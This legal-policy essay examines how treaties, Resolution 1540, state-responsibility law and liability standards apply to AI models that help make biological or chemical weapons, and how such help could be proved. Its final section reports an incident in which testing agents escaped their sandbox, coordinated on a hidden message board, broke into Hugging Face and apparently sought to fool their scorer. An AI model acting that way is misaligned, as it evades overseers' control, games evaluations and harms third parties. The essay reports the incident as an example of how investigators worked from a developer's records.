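Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or weapons for delivering them. The article does not mention design, but design is an early part of development. Members have agreed at their review conferences that the article applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. A state laboratory that designs a pathogen for hostile use is in breach whether or not it uses an AI model.

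Under Article III, members promise not to transfer agents, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever". They also promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire them. Read literally, this second promise does not cover helping a terrorist cell, so a government that coached the five people in the hypothetical case would violate Article III only if it also gave them agents, weapons or equipment. The review conferences have tried to close this gap by declaring that the article covers any recipient, down to the sub-national level.

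Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of these weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. These are the same acts listed in Article I, and assistance is not among them. Country C must therefore outlaw what the five did in their flat. It is much less clear that Article IV obliges country A to outlaw a company's remote help to people in C.

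The Chemical Weapons Convention, drafted twenty years later, has no such gap. Under Article I(1)(d), members may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, and "anyone" includes terrorists. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to a member, and to make it a crime. Each member must therefore make it a crime for companies on its territory to assist a chemical weapons project anywhere in the world. If the five had been making nerve gas, A would have needed a law against knowingly helping them. Members must extend these criminal laws to conduct abroad only for individuals who are their nationals, so A need not prosecute its companies for what they do from foreign offices.

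Resolution 1540 fills much of the gap for biological weapons. The Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all members, including the few that have stayed out of the conventions. Its first three operative paragraphs work differently:

- Paragraph 1 concerns what governments do themselves. They must refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
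- Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make or acquire such weapons, to attempt it, to take part as an accomplice, or to "assist or finance" it.
- Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls to prevent proliferation, including controls over "related materials" and their export.

A footnote defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority in the activities concerned. This covers ordinary AI companies as well as terrorist groups, so A needs a law against a company acting as an accomplice. Another footnote defines related materials to include technology that could be used for the "design" of these weapons, the same word the IDAIS scientists chose twenty years later. However, the technology counts only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it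 on a national control list. A government can bring a model's parameters within paragraph 3 by listing them. If nobody lists them, it can argue that paragraph 3 requires no specific controls on them.

### Whether a model's answer is assistance

One argument for treating AI output as assistance is that the words "in any way" leave no room for an exception based on the medium. A government chemist who emails a synthesis route to a terrorist plainly assists him, and it would be odd if the same government could escape the ban by letting a chatbot send the route. The treaties' purpose also supports this reading, since members declare in the preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention that they want to "exclude completely" the possibility of such weapons being used. The treaty bodies have also begun to treat AI as part of their subject. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in a March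 2026 report the OPCW, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, started a list of ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons.

However, "assist" appears beside "encourage" and "induce", which are both deliberate acts, so the drafters probably had deliberate help in mind. Both conventions also protect the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and governments have let universities and journals publish dual-use research for decades without generally treating publication as a breach. States have read similar words narrowly elsewhere. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids assistance in almost the same terms as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and when Australia ratified it, it declared that it understood "assist" to mean direct physical participation, which would exclude any written answer from an AI system.

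Australia's reading seems too narrow for chemical weapons, since it would excuse even the emailed synthesis route. The point about deliberate help is stronger. The most defensible view is that an AI system's answer can count as assistance, but only if whoever supplies it knows at least roughly what it is for. A government would violate paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540 if it ran a weapons-design model for a terrorist group, but it would not have provided support if its regulators overlooked a company's weak filter, although it might have neglected its duty of prevention.

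A similar limit affects companies, because the national laws that carry out the treaties often require knowledge. The main US statute on biological weapons punishes anyone who "knowingly assists" a foreign state or an organisation. In the hypothetical case, the developer in A sold general access to a model and had never heard of the five, so it would probably not be guilty under such a law. A could also say it had passed the law that paragraph 2 requires.

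Existing law solidly supports banning the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and banning knowingly providing AI help for them. It only weakly supports the model clause's rule on careless developers. The nearest basis for that rule is the duty in Resolution 1540 to maintain "appropriate" and "effective" controls, but each government has wide discretion over what those words require.

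### How far an AI-specific ban has got

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They signed as individuals, so the appeal is evidence of a shared moral view among experts but does not commit any state.

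The campaign's plan was more modest than its deadline suggests, since even complete success would only have started treaty talks. The campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either a non-binding General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them.

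By mid-2026, the campaign had reported contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. The same six dangers came up at every workshop, including AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The campaign also listed leaders who had spoken in favour of binding guardrails, including Chinese Premier Li Qiang and US Vice President JD Vance. But its list of achievements includes no text in which governments accept a ban on AI help with weapons.

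One of these meetings was the Seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London with 76 experts from 16 countries. Schwab and colleagues report that the participants judged red lines necessary in seven areas. These again included weapons of these kinds, but also control of critical infrastructure and "human rights and justice", neither of which is a separate area among the campaign's six. The experts seem to agree much more readily on weapons than on what else the list should include. An agreement covering both lists would be harder to reach than one on weapons alone.

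National laws would be better evidence of what states accept, and Schwab and colleagues searched for them in twenty jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They worked from the original texts and broke each into separate provisions. When a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The 101 documents in the final set contain 127 prohibitions on some use, capability or outcome of AI, of which one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

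The same jurisdictions have eleven provisions on assessing the risk of such weapons, so they call for studying the danger more often than they forbid creating it. Five of the eleven are in EU documents that apply before a model's release. The prohibitions in the study are also poor models for a treaty, because none sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect and 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach. Several jurisdictions address the loss of human control over AI, but in four different ways and with no common threshold.

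Schwab and colleagues found a single weapons prohibition among the twenty governments they studied, which makes it very difficult to claim that a specific ban on AI help with weapons is becoming customary law. The finding does not show that governments permit such help, because the study included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or dealt with a risk specific to it, and it left out defence and national security law. An ordinary criminal statute against helping to make nerve gas would not count, even if it applied to someone who used a chatbot to do so. The study also left out the United States and China.

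### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for an AI-specific ban, have discussed one, but their agreements cover other things. In their first understanding on AI and weapons, in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as reported in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That understanding covers who launches existing weapons, not help with designing new ones.

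During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. The worry at the time was mostly about attacks on banks and other computer networks. On 21 September, after twelve hours of talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the next step would be to define shared protocols for threats that included the proliferation of biological weapons by non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. His September statement is the closest the two governments are known to have come to the subject of the ban, and it was an American official's description of future work.

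The summit in Washington a few days later produced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A terrorist group's use of an American model to work on a pathogen might qualify, and so might a runaway Chinese AI agent, but it is also possible that neither would. Neither Berkowitz nor CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reports any promise about biological weapons among the summit's results. President Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up".

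Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent outlined the dialogue again. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. The list omits biological weapons, which he had named in September, though they may have come under one of the broader headings.

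Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

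On the scale of acceptance, the November understanding ranks no higher than a political declaration, and it was only oral. It also covers a different act. If the five in the hypothetical case had used an American model and lived in China, neither government could cite a bilateral agreement that the other had broken, though the two could discuss the case by telephone and might have some reason to.

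### The contrast with autonomous weapons

Such an understanding is still far from a treaty, as talks in Geneva showed two days after the Shenzhen meeting. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. These discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. At its review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Citing The Guardian, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) adds that Russia dragged out the proceedings to prevent stricter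 limits.

Under the compromise of 21 November, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, so even the legal form is undecided after twelve years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

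A majority of 163 states was not enough, because the conference works by consensus and the opponents included states that build the weapons. Customary law has a similar requirement. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the practice behind a new customary rule should include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For AI models, those are above all the United States and China. If both refused to adopt a ban, it would be hard to call the ban customary law, no matter how many other countries passed identical ones.

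Supporters can negotiate a treaty in another forum. After talks under the same 1980 convention failed to produce a ban on landmines, a group of governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites it as a precedent. But a treaty binds only its members, so if the United States and China stayed out, an AI treaty would not oblige either to police the leading developers, which are mostly American or Chinese. Members could still punish those companies when they did business in members' markets. They could also do that without a treaty, though with less support from one another.

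The two cases differ most in what governments must give up. A government that bans autonomous weapons gives up something its army may want to use, perhaps soon. Governments have already formally renounced biological and chemical weapons, so a ban on AI help for terrorists requires them to give up nothing more. The comparison with autonomous weapons is therefore too pessimistic about a narrow ban that covers only non-state actors. It is fair if the ban also affects what governments do with AI in their own military laboratories, or limits which models their companies may sell.

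### Lewis's objection

Lewis thinks even the narrow agreement is unrealistic. He sets three conditions for an agreement: a shared sense of threat, a shared wish to act, and a small number of participants. In his view, the Cuban Missile Crisis made arms control possible because leaders in Washington and Moscow had the same fear of war, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. He would keep the talks out of the UN and deny companies an equal seat, since each added participant makes agreement less likely. Yet he thinks an agreement without China would have limited value, and he suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down.

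He also doubts that AI changes the danger much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, and that they may well infect the attacker. He says nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car. That omits Japan's plague attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He is right that release is difficult, but terrorists who do not expect to survive have less reason to worry about infecting themselves.

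When he wrote on 31 August 2026, he doubted that China was willing to talk, but within a month Beijing had agreed to a regular dialogue. There were also earlier signs of common ground. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled biological risks. None of this refutes his main claim, because talking is much easier than accepting a binding limit, and the dialogue has not produced one on weapons.

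The best reply to Lewis is that governments do not need to negotiate the ban from scratch. Resolution 1540 is a better precedent than the Cold War treaties. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq had badly divided its permanent members. The United States, Russia and China could all vote for it because it targeted terrorists and smugglers, whom they all feared, and left their own arsenals alone. Lewis's remark that biological weapons are hard to use supports this reply, since states find it easiest to renounce weapons they do not expect to need. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before it negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, but such cheating is less likely under a rule about terrorists, because governments have their own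 reasons to follow it.

Lewis discusses how to supplement the existing agreements. The smallest useful step would be for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on a statement that the bans on development and assistance apply to work done with AI, and that each member must outlaw knowingly providing AI help to non-state groups. They could do this at their next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, the statement would count in deciding what the convention means, and parliaments would not have to ratify a new treaty. It would still not make developers liable for carelessness. Review conferences also take decisions by consensus, so any member could block the statement, as opponents blocked binding rules in Geneva.

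## Who is responsible for prohibited help, and how it could be proved

A sanction needs a target and evidence against that target. In the hypothetical case, the five people in C are easy to sanction because the police caught them with the pathogen. The developer, the deployer and the governments of A and B are harder to sanction because each could truthfully say that someone else grew the pathogen.

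### When a company's act counts as the state's

Under international law, a state is generally not responsible for what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts mostly treat as customary law, sets out whose conduct counts as the state's. Article 4 covers state organs such as armies, ministries and courts. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that a law has given public authority, such as a private company that runs prisons, but only while they exercise that authority. Article 8 covers anyone who in fact acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the students' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

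An army laboratory that retrains a model to design toxins clearly falls under Article 4. A commercial developer seldom fits any of the four rules. Selling to a defence ministry does not make a company an organ of the state, and neither does state ownership of its shares, unless the government uses those shares to direct the conduct in question. That leaves Article 8, where it is hard to decide how much control is enough.

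The leading case on a state's responsibility for crimes by forces it helps is Bosnia's case against Serbia over the war of the 1990s. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that Serbia gave those forces considerable money and military support, paid some of their officers, and could have greatly limited their options by withdrawing its help. The Court still did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. It asked whether Serbia had effective control over the operation in which the crimes took place, a test it had first applied in 1986 to American support for the Nicaraguan contras. It declined to use the looser test of "overall control" that the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia had adopted. *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible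 for Genocide* (Dworkin, 2007) reported that there was too little evidence that the killers acted under Serbian control or direction.

No government is known to support an AI company as closely as Serbia supported the Bosnian Serb army. Contracts, subsidies, cheap electricity and even a ruling party's committee inside the firm are signs of influence, but they don't prove that A directed the developer to help the five. Attempts to attribute a commercial model's ordinary output to a state will therefore nearly always fail. Attribution could succeed if a developer built a weapons model to a government's order, but it would require evidence of that order.

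A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law. Article 16 requires that the helper know the circumstances and that the act would have been a breach if the helper had done it. Suppose A's intelligence service lends a model to country D's secret anthrax programme. If both states are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, the second condition is met and only A's knowledge is in doubt. The Court applied a similar standard to Serbia and found no conclusive proof that Serbia knew of the plan to destroy the Bosnian Muslims when it supplied the aid. Judges Keith and Bennouna thought the same evidence did prove knowledge. Bennouna would also have taken into account what Serbia should have known.

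Article 16 concerns help to states only, so a government's deliberate help to the five would fall under Resolution 1540 instead.

### The duty to prevent

Serbia lost on another ground, because the Court found that it had broken its own duty to prevent genocide. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes the case as the first between two countries over breaches of the Genocide Convention. The duty requires effort rather than success. *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, in Law Times, explains that a state breaches it by manifestly failing to take the measures within its power. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

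This is the realistic way to hold country A legally responsible. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia controlled the killers or that Serbian efforts would have saved anyone, but the Court awarded no compensation because the second point was not proven. Two judges thought the majority had extended the duty too far beyond Serbia's borders. Judge Skotnikov called the result "hardly measurable at all in legal terms", and Judge Tomka would have limited the duty to places and people under a state's control. Tomka's objection is weaker in the AI case because the developer's offices, directors and perhaps its servers are in A.

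A more serious obstacle is that the Court said it was interpreting the Genocide Convention and was not laying down a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. For AI, the duty has to come from Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, from the Chemical Weapons Convention or from Resolution 1540, and it is unclear how far Article IV applies when the weapon is in another country.

The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change helps explain how such a duty works. The Court advised that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A private company's emissions do not become the state's emissions, but a state that fails to regulate them, or that licenses and subsidises fossil fuel production without due care, may be responsible for its own failure. What counts as due diligence depends on the state's means, current science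 and accepted international standards. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one rests on environmental law, so it cannot be applied directly to pathogens, but its reasoning about private companies carries over well.

Due diligence would probably require A to criminalize knowingly helping weapons makers, employ officials who can test a model or at least understand the developer's tests, have the power to order changes, and respond in some way to warnings. A small country that only hosts a deployer would have to do less. A state with the world's leading laboratories would struggle to argue that it lacked the expertise.

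Developers' own publications make it easier to show that a government should have known of a risk. Once Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, the US government could not convincingly claim that it hadn't been told. Governments therefore have a reason not to ask for such findings. The words "should have known" are meant to remove the advantage of not asking, but an outsider would have to show what a diligent ministry would have discovered, which is difficult when the tests don't exist.

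### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main laboratory for enriching uranium. From the 1980s until 2003, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a bomb design. The partners used front companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003, Western governments had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said the government had authorised none of it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. In 2008 Khan withdrew the confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea.

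Pakistan's denial that it approved the sales was not enough to clear it of legal responsibility. Khan headed a government laboratory, and under Article 7 of the Commission's code a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Pakistan had to argue that Khan made the sales as a private businessman. The Dubai companies and his personal profits supported that argument. The sale of used centrifuges from a guarded state facility weakened it, because that would have been hard to do privately.

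Foreign investigators could never settle the matter because Pakistan would not let them question him. Most of what they learned came from outside Pakistan, especially from Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over equipment and papers. Switzerland destroyed some of that evidence, files it had seized from a Swiss family of engineers in the network, on the ground that they included nuclear weapon designs.

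Even with full proof of state involvement, it would be hard to name a binding rule that the sales broke, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Resolution 1540 dates only from April 2004. The United States, which had named Pakistan a major ally in 2004, put sanctions on thirteen people and three companies from the network in January 2009 but none on Pakistan over the network.

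If a second A. Q. Khan appeared today, his government would have to explain why its export laws had not stopped him. Anyone can check what a state's laws prohibit and whether it has prosecuted people for breaking them, but a government can hide an order for decades. The same is true for AI, and this is the best reason to accuse a state of negligence rather than conspiracy when the evidence might support either.

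### What the developer must have known

National law determines what a developer must have intended or known, and lawmakers can choose from roughly five standards. These standards give very different results for hosted models, which users reach through the developer's servers, and for open-weight models.

| Fault required | Hosted model: when the developer is liable | Open-weight model: when the developer is liable |
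|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the weapon made | It published the model for that purpose |
| Knowledge | Staff saw what the five were doing and left the account open | Almost never, since it does not see its users |
| Recklessness | Its tests showed that a simple trick produced critical help, and it sold access anyway | Its tests without refusals showed critical help, and it published anyway |
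| Negligence | It skipped tests or precautions that a reasonable developer would have used | It never tested what strangers could make the model do |
| None | The model gave the help | Any copy gave the help, however much a stranger had altered it |

A knowledge standard is stricter than an intent standard, but it favours developers that don't monitor how their models are used. A company that stores no conversations can avoid liability because it never learns what its users are doing. Courts can limit this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge, as American courts do, but a developer could usually give another reason for keeping no logs, such as its customers' privacy.

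A recklessness standard has a similar problem at an earlier stage. The proof would normally be the developer's own test results, so a company could protect itself by running fewer tests. Under a negligence standard, running fewer tests would not protect the company, which is why the model clause covers what a developer "would have known after reasonable tests".

The last option is liability without fault. Treaties on nuclear accidents, for example, make the operator of a power plant pay whether or not it was careless, usually with a cap on the sum and compulsory insurance. This works for compensation, but it is much less suitable for sanctions meant to condemn a company or change its conduct, since a developer that did everything right would have nothing to change. For open-weight models it would amount to a ban on publication, because the developer would stay liable for every copy.

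### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

A statute might say only that nobody may "aid" the makers of a weapon. American courts have a recent precedent for how such a word applies to a company with millions of users. A 1990 law that Congress extended in 2016 lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. Relatives of Nawras Alassaf, whom an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms.

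The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read "aids and abets" as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had done nothing special for the attack. Their recommendation algorithms matched any content with any user who seemed likely to want it. Failing to remove the group's accounts was not participation, because no law required the companies to remove them. The ruling also matters outside social media, since Mayer Brown (2023) lists banks, energy companies and drug makers among the businesses that have faced such claims.

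The developer in A could rely on almost all of this, since it treated the five like any other subscribers. But the platforms carried messages that the Islamic State had written, whereas a language model composes the answer itself, so a company whose product writes out the missing laboratory step is less obviously a bystander.

Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the Court also left room for liability where a business provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. The Court pointed to a 1943 case about a drug company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. An AI developer would be in a similar position if one account kept triggering its pathogen alarms and the developer kept renewing the subscription. But a dangerous product and a general awareness that some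 buyers misuse it were not enough in 2025, when the Court relied on *Taamneh* to dismiss Mexico's suit against American gunmakers. Mexico had alleged that the gunmakers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers.

The developer of an open-weight model is even further from participating in a misuse, because any dealings it had with the user ended at publication. But the argument from danger is stronger, because by publishing the weights the developer gave up any chance of stopping a misuse it later discovered.

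*Taamneh* interprets one American statute on damages, and Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress the ruling's limits. Congress could choose another standard. But American courts would probably not apply a bare ban on "assisting" weapons makers to a careless developer, so lawmakers who want to cover carelessness have to create a separate duty, as the second paragraph of the model clause does.

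### How much proof is enough

The proof required depends on who is deciding. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state, and applies the same standard to attribution. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the charge. The two standards may not differ much in practice, but showing a failure to prevent means proving fewer secret facts.

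Judges have some ways to cope when the accused holds the evidence. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because only Albania controlled the area. In Bosnia's later case against Serbia, Serbia had withheld parts of certain documents. The Court declined both of Bosnia's requests for unedited copies, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, and merely noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions from Serbia's refusal. Bosnia could use evidence from years of trials at the Yugoslav tribunal, where witnesses were cross-examined. An accuser in an AI case could not count on having that much other evidence.

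The Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better model for AI cases. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention created it by majority vote in June 2018, after Russian vetoes had ended an earlier joint investigation with the UN into attacks in Syria. The organisation already had a fact-finding mission to determine whether an attack had used chemical weapons, and the new team was to identify who was responsible.

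The team tests several possible explanations against the evidence, including any that the accused government offers. The attack on Douma in April 2018 killed 43 people whom the team could name. To investigate it, the team drew on more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples. It compared the damage to two gas cylinders with computer models of their fall, and modelled how the chlorine spread. It also examined the claim that somebody had staged the scene and found nothing to support it. In an earlier case, impurities in sarin from the town of Ltamenah matched the chemistry of Syria's stockpile. Syria refused to cooperate with any of the team's work on these cases.

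The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which many UN inquiries also use. It requires more than suspicion but considerably less proof than a criminal conviction. The team is not a court and imposes no penalties, but member states relied on its work when they suspended some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021. The team can also identify private groups. In 2024 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State had fired mustard gas at the town of Marea.

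For AI, this standard seems about right for a reversible measure, such as a temporary freeze, but too low for a ruinous fine. The more troublesome difference is that sarin carries traces of how it was made, while laboratory advice copied by hand into a notebook does not show which model wrote it.

### Why there are no biological inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western governments believed that biological weapons had little military use, so they accepted a treaty without inspections. The science also made inspections unattractive. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing the stock, but weighing would reveal little about bacteria, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days in ordinary industrial equipment.

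In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers would also object that visits would expose their model weights and training methods.

Biological inspection can work. UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed after Iraq lost a war. Today the UN Secretary-General can send experts when a member state reports the use of a biological weapon. In the hypothetical case nobody had used one, so no international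 team would be available to investigate.

### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after bombs destroyed two American embassies in Africa, US cruise missiles hit the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, killing a watchman. American officials said that soil collected secretly near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX, and that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden. They did not let outsiders test the soil. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the idea. Samples that a chemist later took for the owner, Salah Idris, showed no EMPTA.

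Washington had also frozen about $24 million of Idris's money. He sued, and in May 1999 the Treasury released the money without defending the freeze in court. It never admitted a mistake. The freeze could at least be reversed, unlike the destruction of the factory, which had been a major supplier of medicine to a poor country.

The government had acted on one sample from one source, and nobody else could check it. The equivalent in an AI case would be a single screenshot of a model explaining how to grow a pathogen. Anyone can forge a screenshot in minutes, and even a real one would not show which version of the model answered, what the user had asked before, or whether the advice worked.

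### Evidence in an AI case

Chat logs, if they exist, would usually be the best record of the help. The developer or the deployer holds them, and may delete them after a fixed period or agree with business customers to keep none. In the hypothetical case, the developer might see only one customer, the firm in B, whose traffic mixed questions from the five with those from hundreds of ordinary biologists. The five used false names and could have spread their questions over several accounts. If an open-weight model runs on the user's computer, the developer has no logs.

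Capability tests show what a model can do, but not what it did for a particular user. The developer and any government institute it has given access hold most of these tests. A company may also have changed a hosted model several times since the event. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anybody can download the same file years later, although the version that the culprits altered may be lost.

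To prove fault, an investigator needs safety records, such as risk assessments, alerts and the messages in which managers decided how to respond to them. Companies have some control over whether these records are disclosed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI worked with outside experts who it says were hired to assist its lawyers. In the United States, that arrangement can keep the experts' work confidential in court.

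Insiders can explain what the records leave out, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The law does little to protect employees of foreign developers, and Pakistan showed how easily a state can keep a witness out of reach. An insider may also have a grudge or know only one team's part of the work.

The police in C hold the seized devices. A laptop containing the questions, failed attempts and corrected protocol of the five could link the model's answer to the pathogen, which no developer's log can do alone. But C has the devices only because its police had already found the flat. The strongest case would match each question on the laptop to the developer's log, which requires cooperation between C and either A or the company.

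If a conversation gave critical help with a weapon, the transcript is itself dangerous, and the stronger it is as evidence, the fewer people a court can safely show it to. Switzerland dealt with this problem by destroying the files. It would be better to let a few security-cleared experts for each side read the transcript and report in general terms how much help it gives.

### What investigators learned from OpenAI's records

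The most detailed public example of outsiders working from a developer's records is the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve biology. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, agents (copies of the models acting on their own) escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

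Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an unauthorised message board. From these, the researchers worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also identified the agent that started the board and the one that handed out many of the tasks.

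The transcripts also suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. Even with a written record of the agents' reasoning, which few investigations of human suspects have, it took a large sample to identify the likely motive.

The researchers checked whether their collection was complete by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A weapons inspector could use the same method, but would need a second set of records to compare with the first.

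A second set of records tied OpenAI to the break-in. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and that its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected this evidence separately and their findings matched, whereas the soil evidence from Al-Shifa had no such independent confirmation.

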